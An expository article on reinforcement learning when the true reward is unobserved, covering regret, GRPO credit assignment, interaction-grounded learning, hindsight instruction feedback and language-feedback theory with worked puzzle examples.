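# Learning from step-by-step and language feedback when the true reward is unobserved

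## Unseen rewards, regret and feedback on steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by acting and receiving feedback. In the standard version, the feedback is a number called the reward, which the learner tries to maximize. Often the learner receives no such number, or only one for a long piece of work. For example, a student may get a proof back with a comment but no mark, or a language model may write thousands of words of reasoning and receive a single score for the last line. A *latent reward* is a quantity used to judge the learner that the learner observes only in part or not at all. The learner may instead receive *process-level feedback*, which is any signal about how it reached its result, such as a critique, the position of the first mistake, or a score for each step. The theory of such problems concerns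 when this feedback is enough to learn from and how many attempts it saves compared with a final score alone.

### Policies, states and trajectories

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary. The *state* is the current room temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy could turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it, with no randomness. After each action, the room moves to a new state according to physics that the thermostat does not control.

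A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H$. The *horizon* $H$ is its number of steps, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. A *rollout* is one attempt sampled from a policy, from the start or from some intermediate step. A good policy has a high average return over its rollouts. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, actions, transition rule, reward function and horizon, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

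The same description applies to a language model, which writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods apportion credit, Zhang (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far and the action as the next token. The horizons are long, and Zhang puts a typical reasoning attempt at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and up to 30,000 or more for competition mathematics. In one software-engineering set-up, agents that alternate between writing and using tools averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Researchers therefore often work with coarser actions, such as a reasoning step or a whole turn.

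### Bandits, regret and sample complexity

With a horizon of one, the problem becomes a *bandit*. The learner picks an action, receives feedback, and starts afresh in the next round. Whether a task counts as a bandit depends partly on how it is described. Lambert notes that developers who train on human preferences usually treat a whole response as a single action, although the same response is also a trajectory of several hundred tokens. When the whole response is treated as one action, there are no separate steps to give feedback on.

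The standard measure of a learner's performance over $T$ rounds is its *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r^*(a^*) - r^*(a_t) \big)$$

Here $r^*(a)$ is the true average reward of action $a$, $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ is the action taken in round $t$. If the learner chooses partly at random, one takes the expectation of the regret. Suppose three actions have average rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Over ten rounds, a learner takes the first action four times, the second five times and the third once. Its regret is 4 × 0 + 5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 2.2. A learner that settles permanently on the second action loses 0.3 in every round from then on, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than $T$, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. Algorithms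 that achieve this are called *no-regret* algorithms.

A learner that always takes the action that looks best so far can have regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2; the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each once. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on that trial, so its estimate stays at 0 and the learner never tries it again, losing an average of 1/4 per round forever. Algorithms that deliberately explore avoid this problem. With $A$ actions, $T$ rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the best of them have regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$, and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. This is the benchmark for a learner that sees a reward after every action.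 Ignoring constants, ten actions and 10,000 rounds give a regret of about 316, or 0.03 per round.

Regret accumulates with every poor action the learner takes, but sometimes only the end result matters, as when an engineer tests several designs and ships one. In that case the learner recommends one action after its last round, and its *simple regret* is how much worse that action is than the best one. In the three-action example, a learner that recommends the first action has a simple regret of 0, however much regret it accumulated earlier. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck and Munos, 2008) reports a general lower bound on simple regret that rises as cumulative regret falls, since a learner that keeps taking the apparent best action collects little evidence about the others. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit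 Problems* (2012) gives this bound as $\exp(-C \cdot \text{Regret})$ for some constant $C > 0$. If cumulative regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, simple regret can fall no faster than a negative power of that number. Strategies that only explore can make it fall exponentially.

*Sample complexity* is the number of attempts or data points a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, such as a recommendation within 0.1 of the best action with 95 per cent probability. The term also applies to a learner that only studies a fixed set of past attempts. In that case, the number also depends on *coverage*, which is how well the data include the states and actions that other policies would reach.

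Regret still makes sense when the reward is latent, because its formula doesn't require the learner to see $r^*$. An outside evaluator can calculate the regret.

### Three senses in which a reward is latent

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a stylised reasoning problem in which a learner must find a hidden solution of several steps. The learner submits a complete attempt, and the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four steps, each a digit from 0 to 9, and the hidden solution is 3‑1‑7‑4. A learner that submits 3‑1‑5‑4 has three steps right but earns 0. It might then learn only that the attempt is wrong, or that the first mistake is at step three, or that step three should have been 7, or it might receive the whole solution. The reward is 0 in all four cases, but the number of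 attempts the learner needs differs enormously depending on how much information the feedback contains.

In the first sense of "latent", the learner never sees a reward. In the protocol of Xu and colleagues, the agent takes an action $A_t$ in round $t$, earns a reward $R_t = r^*(A_t)$ that it does not observe, and receives a piece of text. For the attempt 3‑1‑5‑4, the text might be "your third step is wrong". The attempt's reward of 0 is used only for evaluation, so the learner has to work out from the text alone which attempts would score well.

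In the second case, every step has its own reward, but the learner sees only the sum. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study this case in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, using a fixed dataset of past trajectories. Suppose each correct step in our example now earns a quarter of a point. The attempt 3‑1‑5‑4 then earns 0.75, so the learner can tell that one step failed, but not which one. Jia and colleagues give a sample complexity result, which bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best one for a given amount of data, whereas Xu and colleagues bound regret over rounds of interaction.

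In the third case, which developers of reasoning models usually face, a program can check the final answer, but nobody checks the steps. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on training such models, gives the usual formal version, in which a verifier returns 1 or 0 at the end and every intermediate reward is zero. Strictly speaking, no reward is hidden. But a learner that submits 3‑1‑5‑4 and sees the 0 does not learn that its first two steps were worth keeping. In the second case, the step rewards exist and the learner sees only their sum, so one can hope to recover them from enough totals. In the third, someone must first decide what the quality of a step means.

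Most experiments with language models belong to the third case. Zhang surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and describes a field that relies increasingly on sparse outcome rewards. Most of the theory of language feedback belongs to the first case. A theorem and an experiment can therefore both concern "feedback on steps" but address different problems, so applying a conclusion from one to the other requires separate justification.

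### Scores for attempts and scores for steps

*Outcome supervision* means training on one score for a whole attempt, while *process supervision* means training on a score or label for each step. Jia and colleagues write the same record in two formats. The outcome format is $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, R)$, with a single total $R$ at the end, and the process format is $(s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H)$, with a reward after each step.

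Scores from people are expensive, so developers often train a second model to predict them. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores the whole attempt, and a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. Lambert explains that many ORMs output a probability after every token, but all those predictions have the same training target, which is whether the final answer was right. An attempt that makes a mistake halfway and reaches the right answer by luck is therefore labeled correct at every token. A PRM has a separate target at the end of each step, typically −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. This target records whether the step is sound, which may differ from whether the attempt is heading for the right answer.

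The format of the data does not determine the kind of reward model a developer can train. For example, a developer with only an answer checker can build a process reward model (PRM) by running several rollouts from an intermediate step and labeling that step with the share that reach a correct answer.

Reinforcement learning has an older way to express what a step is worth, using three quantities. The *value* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the learner follows the policy from there. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows the policy. The *advantage* $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. When the only reward is a final 1 or 0, the value is the probability of success.

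All three depend on the policy that completes the remaining steps. In the four-step example, a policy that picks digits at random succeeds with probability 0.0001 from the start and 0.001 after a correct first step, so that step has an advantage of 0.0009. For a policy that picks the right digit nine times in ten, the probabilities are 0.656 and 0.729, so the same step has an advantage of 0.073. A PRM trained on correctness labels would ideally give the step the same score in both cases.

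### One score for every token

When the answer can be checked and text is the only environment, a token's advantage is the change in the probability of success from just before the token to just after it. *OPPO* treats this change as the ideal credit for a token, and notes that the changes along an attempt add up to the final reward minus the value at the start. Estimating these changes requires a value for every intermediate state, which usually comes from a second large model trained alongside the first.

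GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that model. It samples a group of attempts at the same question, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in the attempt. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. If the nine-in-ten policy makes four attempts, of which three succeed and the fourth is 3‑1‑5‑4, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of the failed attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and every token of the others gets +0.58. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantage is the same for every token in an attempt, and points out that idle preamble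 therefore gets as much credit as the one step that decided the outcome. In tasks with many turns, according to *ProCAP* (2026), harmful turns in successful attempts gain credit and useful turns in failed ones lose it. If all the attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no signal.

| Step of 3‑1‑5‑4 | Right? | Chance of success, before and after | True advantage | Credit under GRPO |
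| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | yes | 0.656 → 0.729 | +0.073 | −1.73 |
| 1 | yes | 0.729 → 0.810 | +0.081 | −1.73 |
| 5 | no | 0.810 → 0 | −0.810 | −1.73 |
| 4 | yes | 0 → 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

GRPO also has a process-supervised form. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a PRM scores every step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

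*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, nonetheless finds that most training methods for language models compute advantages from complete trajectories and give every token the same signal. This uniform credit works because the errors largely average out. A filler phrase that appears equally often in good and bad attempts gets pushed up about as much as down, while a step that appears mostly in good attempts becomes more likely. As Lambert sets out, weighting every token by the whole attempt's reward gives the right direction of improvement on average, and using the true advantage gives it with the least noise. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a bias towards questions on which nearly all attempts score alike.) The main drawback of uniform credit is therefore that it needs more attempts, and the number rises with the length of the trajectory.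 Zhang calls the method a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories. In a long agent task, a single wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

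## When feedback can identify a reward that is never shown

A learner that never sees its reward has to infer it from the feedback, which is impossible without some knowledge of how the two are related. Suppose a smart speaker can play jazz or the news, and its user responds with a hum or a click of the tongue. In one world, the user wants jazz, hums when pleased and clicks when annoyed. In another, the user wants the news, clicks when pleased and hums when annoyed. Jazz produces a hum and the news produces a click in both worlds, so the speaker gets identical data however long it experiments. If it plays jazz in $N$ of $T$ rounds, its regret is $T - N$ in the first world and $N$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so the regret is at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds.

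*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version. Every environment has a counterpart with opposite rewards and the same feedback after every action, so no amount of data distinguishes the two. The paper also shows that feedback can contain the reward and still be useless. If the situation and action determine the reward, and the feedback only repeats them, anyone who knew the rule could work out the reward from the feedback. But the learner doesn't know the rule, and it already has the situation and action. Any method with a guarantee therefore has to assume something about how feedback relates to reward.

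### Learning a decoder and a policy together

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) proposed one such assumption. Its motivating examples include a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's nerve signals and a robot that learns a person's own hand gestures. In each round, the learner observes a context $x$ (for example, the user's request), picks one of $K$ actions and receives a feedback vector $y$, such as a recording of a gesture. The environment also generates a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, which the learner never sees. The paper assumes that, given the reward, the feedback is independent of the context and the action. For example, a pleased user would make the same kinds of gesture regardless of the request or what the robot did.

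The learner looks for a *decoder* $\psi$, a function that turns each piece of feedback into a guess between 0 and 1 at the reward. It can't simply choose the policy and decoder with the highest decoded reward, because a decoder that outputs 1 for everything would win. It instead measures the improvement over a policy that the designer knows to be bad, such as random guessing:

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi$$

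The left side contains average decoded rewards, which the learner can estimate. On the right side, $V(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, and $\Delta\psi$ is the decoder's average output when the reward is 1 minus its average output when the reward is 0. The equation follows from the independence assumption, under which the decoder makes the same kinds of mistake for every policy. When $\Delta\psi$ is positive, an imperfect decoder shrinks the differences between policies but keeps their order. A decoder that always outputs 1 has $\Delta\psi = 0$, so its average output is the same for every policy.

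The mirror-image problem remains, because the product is also positive when both factors are negative. If the task is to name a handwritten digit, random guessing earns 0.1. A perfect policy with a correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while a policy that is always wrong, with a decoder that reverses success and failure, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The learner chooses the pair with the higher score, which is the correct one. With only two actions, random guessing earns 0.5 and both pairs score 0.5, so the learner can't tell them apart, as in the smart speaker example. The method therefore requires random actions to fail clearly more often than they succeed.

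The E2G algorithm alternates between random exploration and using the best policy found so far. Its regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, divided by a factor for the quality of the decoder, plus the regret from an initial period in which it collects enough data to tell success from failure. Ignoring constants, the first term is about 1,000 for $K = 10$ actions and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, compared with 316 for a learner that sees its rewards. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that hiding the reward must increase regret that much.

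In an experiment with 60,000 handwritten digits, the learner saw a picture of a 1 after a correct guess and a picture of a 0 after a wrong one, but was not told what the pictures meant. It reached 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent for a learner that saw the true reward of each guess and 90.6 per cent for one trained on the correct labels.

When the feedback is only ones and zeros, a learner can sort it into two groups and then work out which means success. Xie, Langford and colleagues construct ten tasks to show that this doesn't work in general. In task $i$, a correct guess produces a picture of the digit $i$, and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine digits at random. Under random guessing, every digit appears a tenth of the time in all ten tasks. A method that uses only the feedback therefore has to decode all ten tasks in the same way, and in at least one of them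 it learns a policy that is never right. Their method avoids this by checking which feedback becomes more common when the policy changes.

### Gestures that vary with the item or the user

Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* that when the context is the user and the action is the item shown, the 2021 assumption means that all users express their preferences in the same way for all content. A streaming service user who nods at a film they like but taps a foot to a song they like breaks this assumption.

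Xie, Saran and colleagues let the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward, which covers the nod and the tap. They give an example in which the original method goes badly wrong. There are ten contexts and ten actions, the right action is the one whose number matches the context, and the feedback is the action's number, plus one if the action was right (with 11 counted as 1). The best policy then scores 0 on the 2021 objective with any decoder, because it produces every feedback number equally often, just as random guessing does. A policy that always plays action 1, with a decoder that treats the number 1 as success, scores 0.8. (The paper pairs this policy with a different decoder and gives 0.9, but that pair scores 0 under the paper's own feedback rule. The conclusion still holds.)

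The solution handles each action separately. Using only the rounds in which the learner took a given action, such as showing a particular film, it trains one function to predict the reward from the context and another to decode it from the feedback, and it maximises the covariance between the two. Once the action is fixed, context and feedback are related only through the reward, so any covariance between the functions must come from the reward. The decoded reward may still be reversed, with high values where the true reward is low. To correct this, the designer must know, for each action, a policy whose average reward when it takes that action is clearly below one half, or clearly above it. The number of examples required by the guarantee grows with the cube of the number of actions.

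On 271 classification datasets in which the feedback included the action, this method averaged 35.7 per cent accuracy. The 2021 method averaged 15.7 per cent, which is worse than always giving the same answer (25.3 per cent), and a learner that saw the reward averaged 58.0 per cent. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method averaged 50.1 per cent, much closer to the 58.4 per cent of the learner that saw the reward.

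The new assumption still requires all users to give feedback in the same way, so it fails if one person nods at films they like and another nods at films they dislike. Maghakian and colleagues instead let feedback differ between users, but assume that each user responds in the same way to every item. This suits a service with many different users, but it excludes someone who nods at films they like and taps along to songs they like.

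The decoder tries to guess the action from the user and the feedback. Suppose a service shows one of five films at random, and a user likes exactly one of them. If the user gives the sign of pleasure, the film shown must have been the favourite, so the probability that the favourite was shown rises from 0.2 to 1. If the user gives the sign of displeasure, each of the other four films has a probability of only 0.25. The decoder infers a reward whenever the probability of the film shown is more than twice what it was before the feedback. The method doesn't need to compare users, and it can tell which sign means pleasure because pleasure is rare.

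The rule fails when dislike is as rare as liking. On real recommendation data, Maghakian and colleagues found that a two-state version sometimes maximised obviously negative feedback, because most users ignore most content and rarely react strongly either way. They added a third state for indifference and gave the learner some examples of definitely negative feedback.

They offered no regret bound. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved one of order $T^{2/3}$ in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. The proof assumes that the average rewards of the $K$ actions add up to less than $K/2$ in every context, and that the best action stands out enough from the rest. It replaces the decoder's sharp threshold with a ramp, so that a small error in the estimated probability can't flip the decoded reward from 0 to 1. The resulting decoder never overestimates the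 reward on average and is exact for the best action, which is enough to find the best policy. In their digit task, a correct guess produced a picture of the next digit and a wrong guess produced a picture of the previous one, so a picture of a 4 meant success if the original digit was 3 and failure if it was 5. The learner reached 90.3 per cent accuracy with the ramp and 89.4 per cent with the threshold. This difference is too small to show that the ramp helps in practice, given four runs and standard deviations of about four points.

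Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, keep the original assumption but train the decoder to satisfy it, by penalising any information about the context and action that remains in the feedback once the decoded reward is known. When they replaced 10 per cent of the feedback with various kinds of noise, some of which broke the assumption, accuracy on the digit task fell from 82 per cent to between 65 and 74 per cent. Their method beat E2G at every noise level they tried, but they prove nothing about users who systematically break the assumption.

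| Version | Besides the reward, feedback may depend on | Signs differ by item | Signs differ by user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021 | nothing | fails | fails |
| Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022 | the action | works | fails |
| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022; Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | the context | fails | works |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | nothing, in theory | no guarantee | no guarantee |

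None of these versions covers signs that vary with both the item and the user. A service could apply the 2022 method to each user's data separately, but it would have to learn every code from scratch.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the personal-code version to attempts of several steps, with one piece of feedback at the end. The regret bound rises to order $T^{3/4}$, partly because the learner must first learn how to reach each final state often enough to decode feedback there. Some final states also give the same average reward whatever the learner does, as when a chatbot is stuck and every available reply is useless. Feedback in such a state can't show whether that constant reward is high or low, so the designer has to supply the value. In a simulation where the meaning of the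 feedback reversed with the context, the learner earned about 0.7 per episode, close to the best possible 0.729. Because the feedback in this model depends only on the context, the final state and the reward, it can't indicate which earlier step went wrong.

### Naming the instruction that a response would have satisfied

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, avoid the decoding problem by having a teacher reply in the same language as the instructions. In each round:

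1. The learner receives a context $s$, such as the layout of a house, and an instruction $x$, such as "go to the kitchen".
2. It produces a response $y$, which could be a whole trajectory. Suppose it walks to the bedroom.
3. The teacher describes the response with an instruction $x'$ that suits it, here "go to the bedroom", drawn from a distribution $P(\cdot \mid y, s)$ that the learner doesn't know.
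4. The latent reward is $P(x \mid y, s)$, the probability that the teacher would have described the response with the original instruction.

This is easier to collect than a demonstration, since almost anyone can say where a robot went but few people can steer one. There is also no mirror-image world, because the teacher's own descriptions define the reward. If the learner scores a description 1 when it matches the instruction and 0 otherwise, the average score is exactly the latent reward. With free-form language, exact matches would be very rare, so most of the useful information is in the descriptions that don't match. The trip to the bedroom fails the current instruction but shows the learner what to do when someone asks for the bedroom.

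Misra and colleagues prove that, even with such feedback, the number of attempts a learner needs can still depend on $K$, the number of possible responses. Their proof uses one context and two instructions, A and B, which the learner receives equally often. The teacher describes every response as A or B with probability one half each, except for one special response, which it describes as A with probability $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$. The special response is the best answer to A, and any other response is a best answer to B. Each wrong choice lowers the reward by $\sqrt{K/T}$.

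To detect a bias of that size in one response, the learner needs about $T/K$ trials of it, so testing all $K$ responses takes about $T$ rounds, the whole run. The learner therefore loses $\sqrt{K/T}$ per round in a constant fraction of the $T$ rounds, giving a regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. More exactly, for any algorithm and large enough $K$ and $T$, in at least one such world the regret is at least $\sqrt{KT}/8$ with probability at least $1/(4e)$, or about 9 per cent. An ordinary bandit with visible rewards has regret of the same order. A robot that chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has about a million possible responses, so it would need well over a million rounds before this bound allowed a small average loss.

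The lower bound depends on responses that have nothing in common, so that testing one reveals nothing about the others. Misra and colleagues therefore study a *low-rank* teacher, for which

$$P(x \mid y, s) = f^*(x)^\top g^*(y, s)$$

Here $g^*$ represents each response in its context as $d$ numbers, and $f^*$ gives the weights that turn those numbers into the probability of instruction $x$. The learner knows $g^*$ and must learn $f^*$. A description of one route to the bedroom now helps it predict the descriptions of similar routes.

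Their algorithm, LORIL, fits $f^*$ to all past descriptions. For each possible response, it estimates the probability that the teacher would use the given instruction, adds a bonus that is larger for responses unlike those already tried, and picks the response with the highest total. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the class of functions that contains $f^*$. The number of possible responses does not appear in this bound, but the algorithm can still require heavy computation because it has to find the best of them in every round. The assumption that the learner knows $g^*$ is also strong, and they leave the case where the learner has to discover it to future work.

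In a simulation that satisfied the assumptions, LORIL had 12.3 per cent less regret than the next best method. Its advantage was 4.8 per cent in an image-selection task that violated the low-rank assumption and used features learned from unlabelled images in place of $g^*$. Neither task was designed to be hard to explore, so these results are only a mild test of the bonus.

Robotics researchers use the same idea without the guarantees. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to GRPO, which gets no signal when every attempt in a group fails. When a group's average reward is low, a vision-language model takes a video of a failed attempt and generates an instruction that describes the attempt. The method then scores every attempt in the group against that instruction, because scores for different instructions would not be comparable.

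*Hindsight Planner* (2024) explains a drawback of relabelling. The new instructions describe what the learner happened to do, so their distribution can differ from that of the instructions people give. A robot that never climbs the stairs collects no descriptions of trips upstairs, even if people often ask it to go there. Training on the relabelled data can then produce a policy that is good at the wrong mixture of tasks, particularly when data are scarce. LORIL's exploration bonus addresses this by favouring responses unlike those the learner has already tried.

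### What the learner keeps and what it discards

The two frameworks keep different parts of the feedback. Suppose a learner submits 3‑1‑5‑4 to the four-step puzzle whose solution is 3‑1‑7‑4, and gets the reply "your third step is wrong". Interaction-grounded learning reduces this reply to one bit, failure. The 2021 assumption rules out such a reply, because the step it mentions depends on the action. The action-inclusive version allows it, but still uses it only to decide whether the reward is 0 or 1. This makes sense for a hum or a brain signal, where the code is unknown and one bit may be all that can be recovered. With a written critique, it discards information that would shorten the search, such as which step is wrong.

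A hindsight teacher would instead name a different puzzle that 3‑1‑5‑4 does solve. The learner keeps this full description and can use it if that puzzle comes up. But it isn't told where the attempt failed on the original puzzle, and it can apply the description to other responses only through features such as $g^*$. To use the position of the error, a learner must be able to interpret the sentence. Xu and colleagues assume this ability in the form of a *hypothesis verifier*, which tests whether a guess about the environment is consistent with the feedback. They build their algorithm, HELiX, on this verifier.

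## How informative feedback reduces regret

A learner that understands the sentence "your third step is wrong" can rule out every solution that the sentence contradicts, including solutions it has never tried. *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025; revised for ICML 2026) turns this idea into a theory. It gives conditions under which a learner can do well without seeing any reward, a measure of how much a given kind of feedback helps, and an algorithm, HELiX, with a regret bound.

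### Hypotheses and the verifier

In each round $t$, the learner chooses an action $A_t$ from a finite set and receives text $O_t$ drawn from a distribution $f^*(A_t)$. It never sees its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A whole attempt counts as one action, so this is a bandit problem in which the learner observes text instead of the reward.

A *hypothesis* $\eta$ describes the environment fully enough to determine, for every action $a$, the reward $r_\eta(a)$ and the distribution $f_\eta(a)$ of the feedback. In the four-step puzzle, where the learner must find four hidden digits, one hypothesis is "the solution is 3‑1‑7‑4, and the teacher names the first wrong step". For a film service, a hypothesis could describe a user's tastes. The learner starts with a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses, which may be enormous but must contain the true one, $\eta^*$.

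One of the theory's three assumptions is that the learner knows the *reward mapping*, meaning it can work out what each action would earn if any given hypothesis were true. This is easy in the puzzle, because an attempt earns 1 if it matches the hypothetical solution and 0 otherwise. The learner does not have to know the corresponding mapping for feedback, which would be a much stronger requirement because it would mean predicting the wording of a critique.

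The learner also has a *hypothesis verifier*, a function $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ that returns 0 if hypothesis $\eta$ is consistent with feedback $o$ on action $a$, and a positive loss of at most 1 if it isn't. Suppose the learner submits 3‑1‑5‑4, and the teacher replies that the first mistake is at step three. The hypothesis 3‑1‑7‑4 gets a loss of 0, while 3‑2‑7‑4 gets a positive loss because it implies that the first mistake is at step two.

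A verifier scores how well hypotheses fit the feedback, whereas a reward model scores actions. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a learner earns 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. The learner bets on tails, and the feedback is that the coin landed heads. A reward model would give the bet 0. The verifier gives "the coin has two heads" a loss of 0 and "the coin has two tails" a loss of 1. A hypothesis can therefore fit the feedback perfectly even when the action earned the lowest possible reward, and the learner now knows to bet on heads.

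The remaining assumption is that feedback is *unbiased*. If a hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis may have a lower average loss on the feedback that results. Let $\bar\ell_a(\eta' \mid \eta)$ be the average loss of $\eta'$ on feedback about action $a$ when $\eta$ is true. The condition is then

$$\bar\ell_a(\eta \mid \eta)\;\le\;\bar\ell_a(\eta' \mid \eta) \quad \text{for all } a,\ \eta \text{ and } \eta'$$

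Individual pieces of feedback can be misleading, as long as the errors average out. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and the verifier's loss is the squared difference between the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the probability of heads under the hypothesis. The true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for "always heads" and 0.37 for "heads 30 per cent of the time", so the assumption that feedback is unbiased holds. If the loss is the absolute difference instead, the true hypothesis averages 0.42 and "always heads" averages 0.30. A learner with that verifier would choose the wrong hypothesis, although the feedback is the same. Whether feedback is unbiased therefore depends on the verifier as well as the teacher.

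These assumptions don't guarantee that learning is possible. Random text satisfies them if the verifier gives every hypothesis a loss of 0. The smart speaker whose user might hum in pleasure or in annoyance also satisfies them, because both explanations fit all the feedback the speaker receives. In interaction-grounded learning, the designer has to rule out such opposite explanations with further assumptions. Xu and colleagues allow them and measure how they affect the problem's difficulty.

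### Counting failures in the four-step puzzle

Suppose the learner in the four-step puzzle only submits solutions consistent with all the feedback so far. How many times it fails before it succeeds depends on what it learns from each failure.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Failures at worst | Failures on average | At worst with ten steps | Order of growth in Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
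| Only that it failed | 9,999 | about 5,000 | 9,999,999,999 | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ |
| The first wrong step | 36 | 18 | 90 | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ |
| The first wrong step and its correction | 4 | 3.6 | 10 | $L$ |
| The whole solution | 1 | about 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, $L$ is the number of steps (here 4) and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of options at each step (here 10). The averages assume that every solution is equally likely.

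With the reward alone, each failure rules out only the combination just tried, so the learner may have to try all the other 9,999. If it also learns the position of the first mistake, it can keep the digits before that position and try a new digit there, so it fails at most nine times per step. The total number of failures then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. A correction also gives the right digit, so the learner fails at most once per step, however many options there are.

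If the teacher gives feedback on every step, marking each of the four digits right or wrong, the learner can search all four positions at once and fails at most nine times, however long the puzzle is. Xu and colleagues give an example with a hidden string of zeros and ones, where the learner is told which of its bits are correct. It fails at most once, because it can then flip the wrong bits. If it saw only the reward, it might fail more than a million times on a string of twenty bits.

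The saving is this large because the reward is so uninformative. If the learner earned a quarter of a point for each correct digit and saw the total, it could find the digits one at a time by changing one position and watching the score.

### The eluder dimension and its transfer version

Counting failures works for puzzles with definite answers, but rewards can be graded and feedback noisy. Russo and Van Roy introduced a more general measure in 2013, the *eluder dimension*, for learners that see their rewards. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. An action $a$ is *$\epsilon$-dependent* on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if any two functions in $\mathcal{R}$ that nearly agree on the earlier actions also nearly agree on $a$:

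$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(a_i)-r'(a_i)\big)^2\le\epsilon^2 \;\Longrightarrow\; |r(a)-r'(a)|\le\epsilon$$

If this fails for some pair of functions, the action is *$\epsilon$-independent* of the earlier ones, and a learner who knows the earlier actions' rewards may still mispredict its reward. The eluder dimension at scale $\epsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\epsilon' \geq \epsilon$, every action is $\epsilon'$-independent of those before it.

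Suppose a courier earns an unknown rate per kilometre plus an unknown rate per kilogram. After one long trip with a light parcel and one short trip with a heavy parcel, the courier can calculate the pay for any other trip, so only about two trips can be surprising. More generally, for rewards that are linear in $d$ unknown numbers, the eluder dimension grows in proportion to $d$, up to a logarithmic factor, according to *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022). The four-step puzzle, by contrast, has an eluder dimension of 9,999, because each attempt reveals nothing about the others until only one is left.

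The *transfer eluder dimension* of Xu and colleagues keeps the right side of this condition and changes the left. Two hypotheses now count as nearly agreeing on the earlier actions if the verifier can hardly tell them apart from the feedback:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2 \;\Longrightarrow\; |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$$

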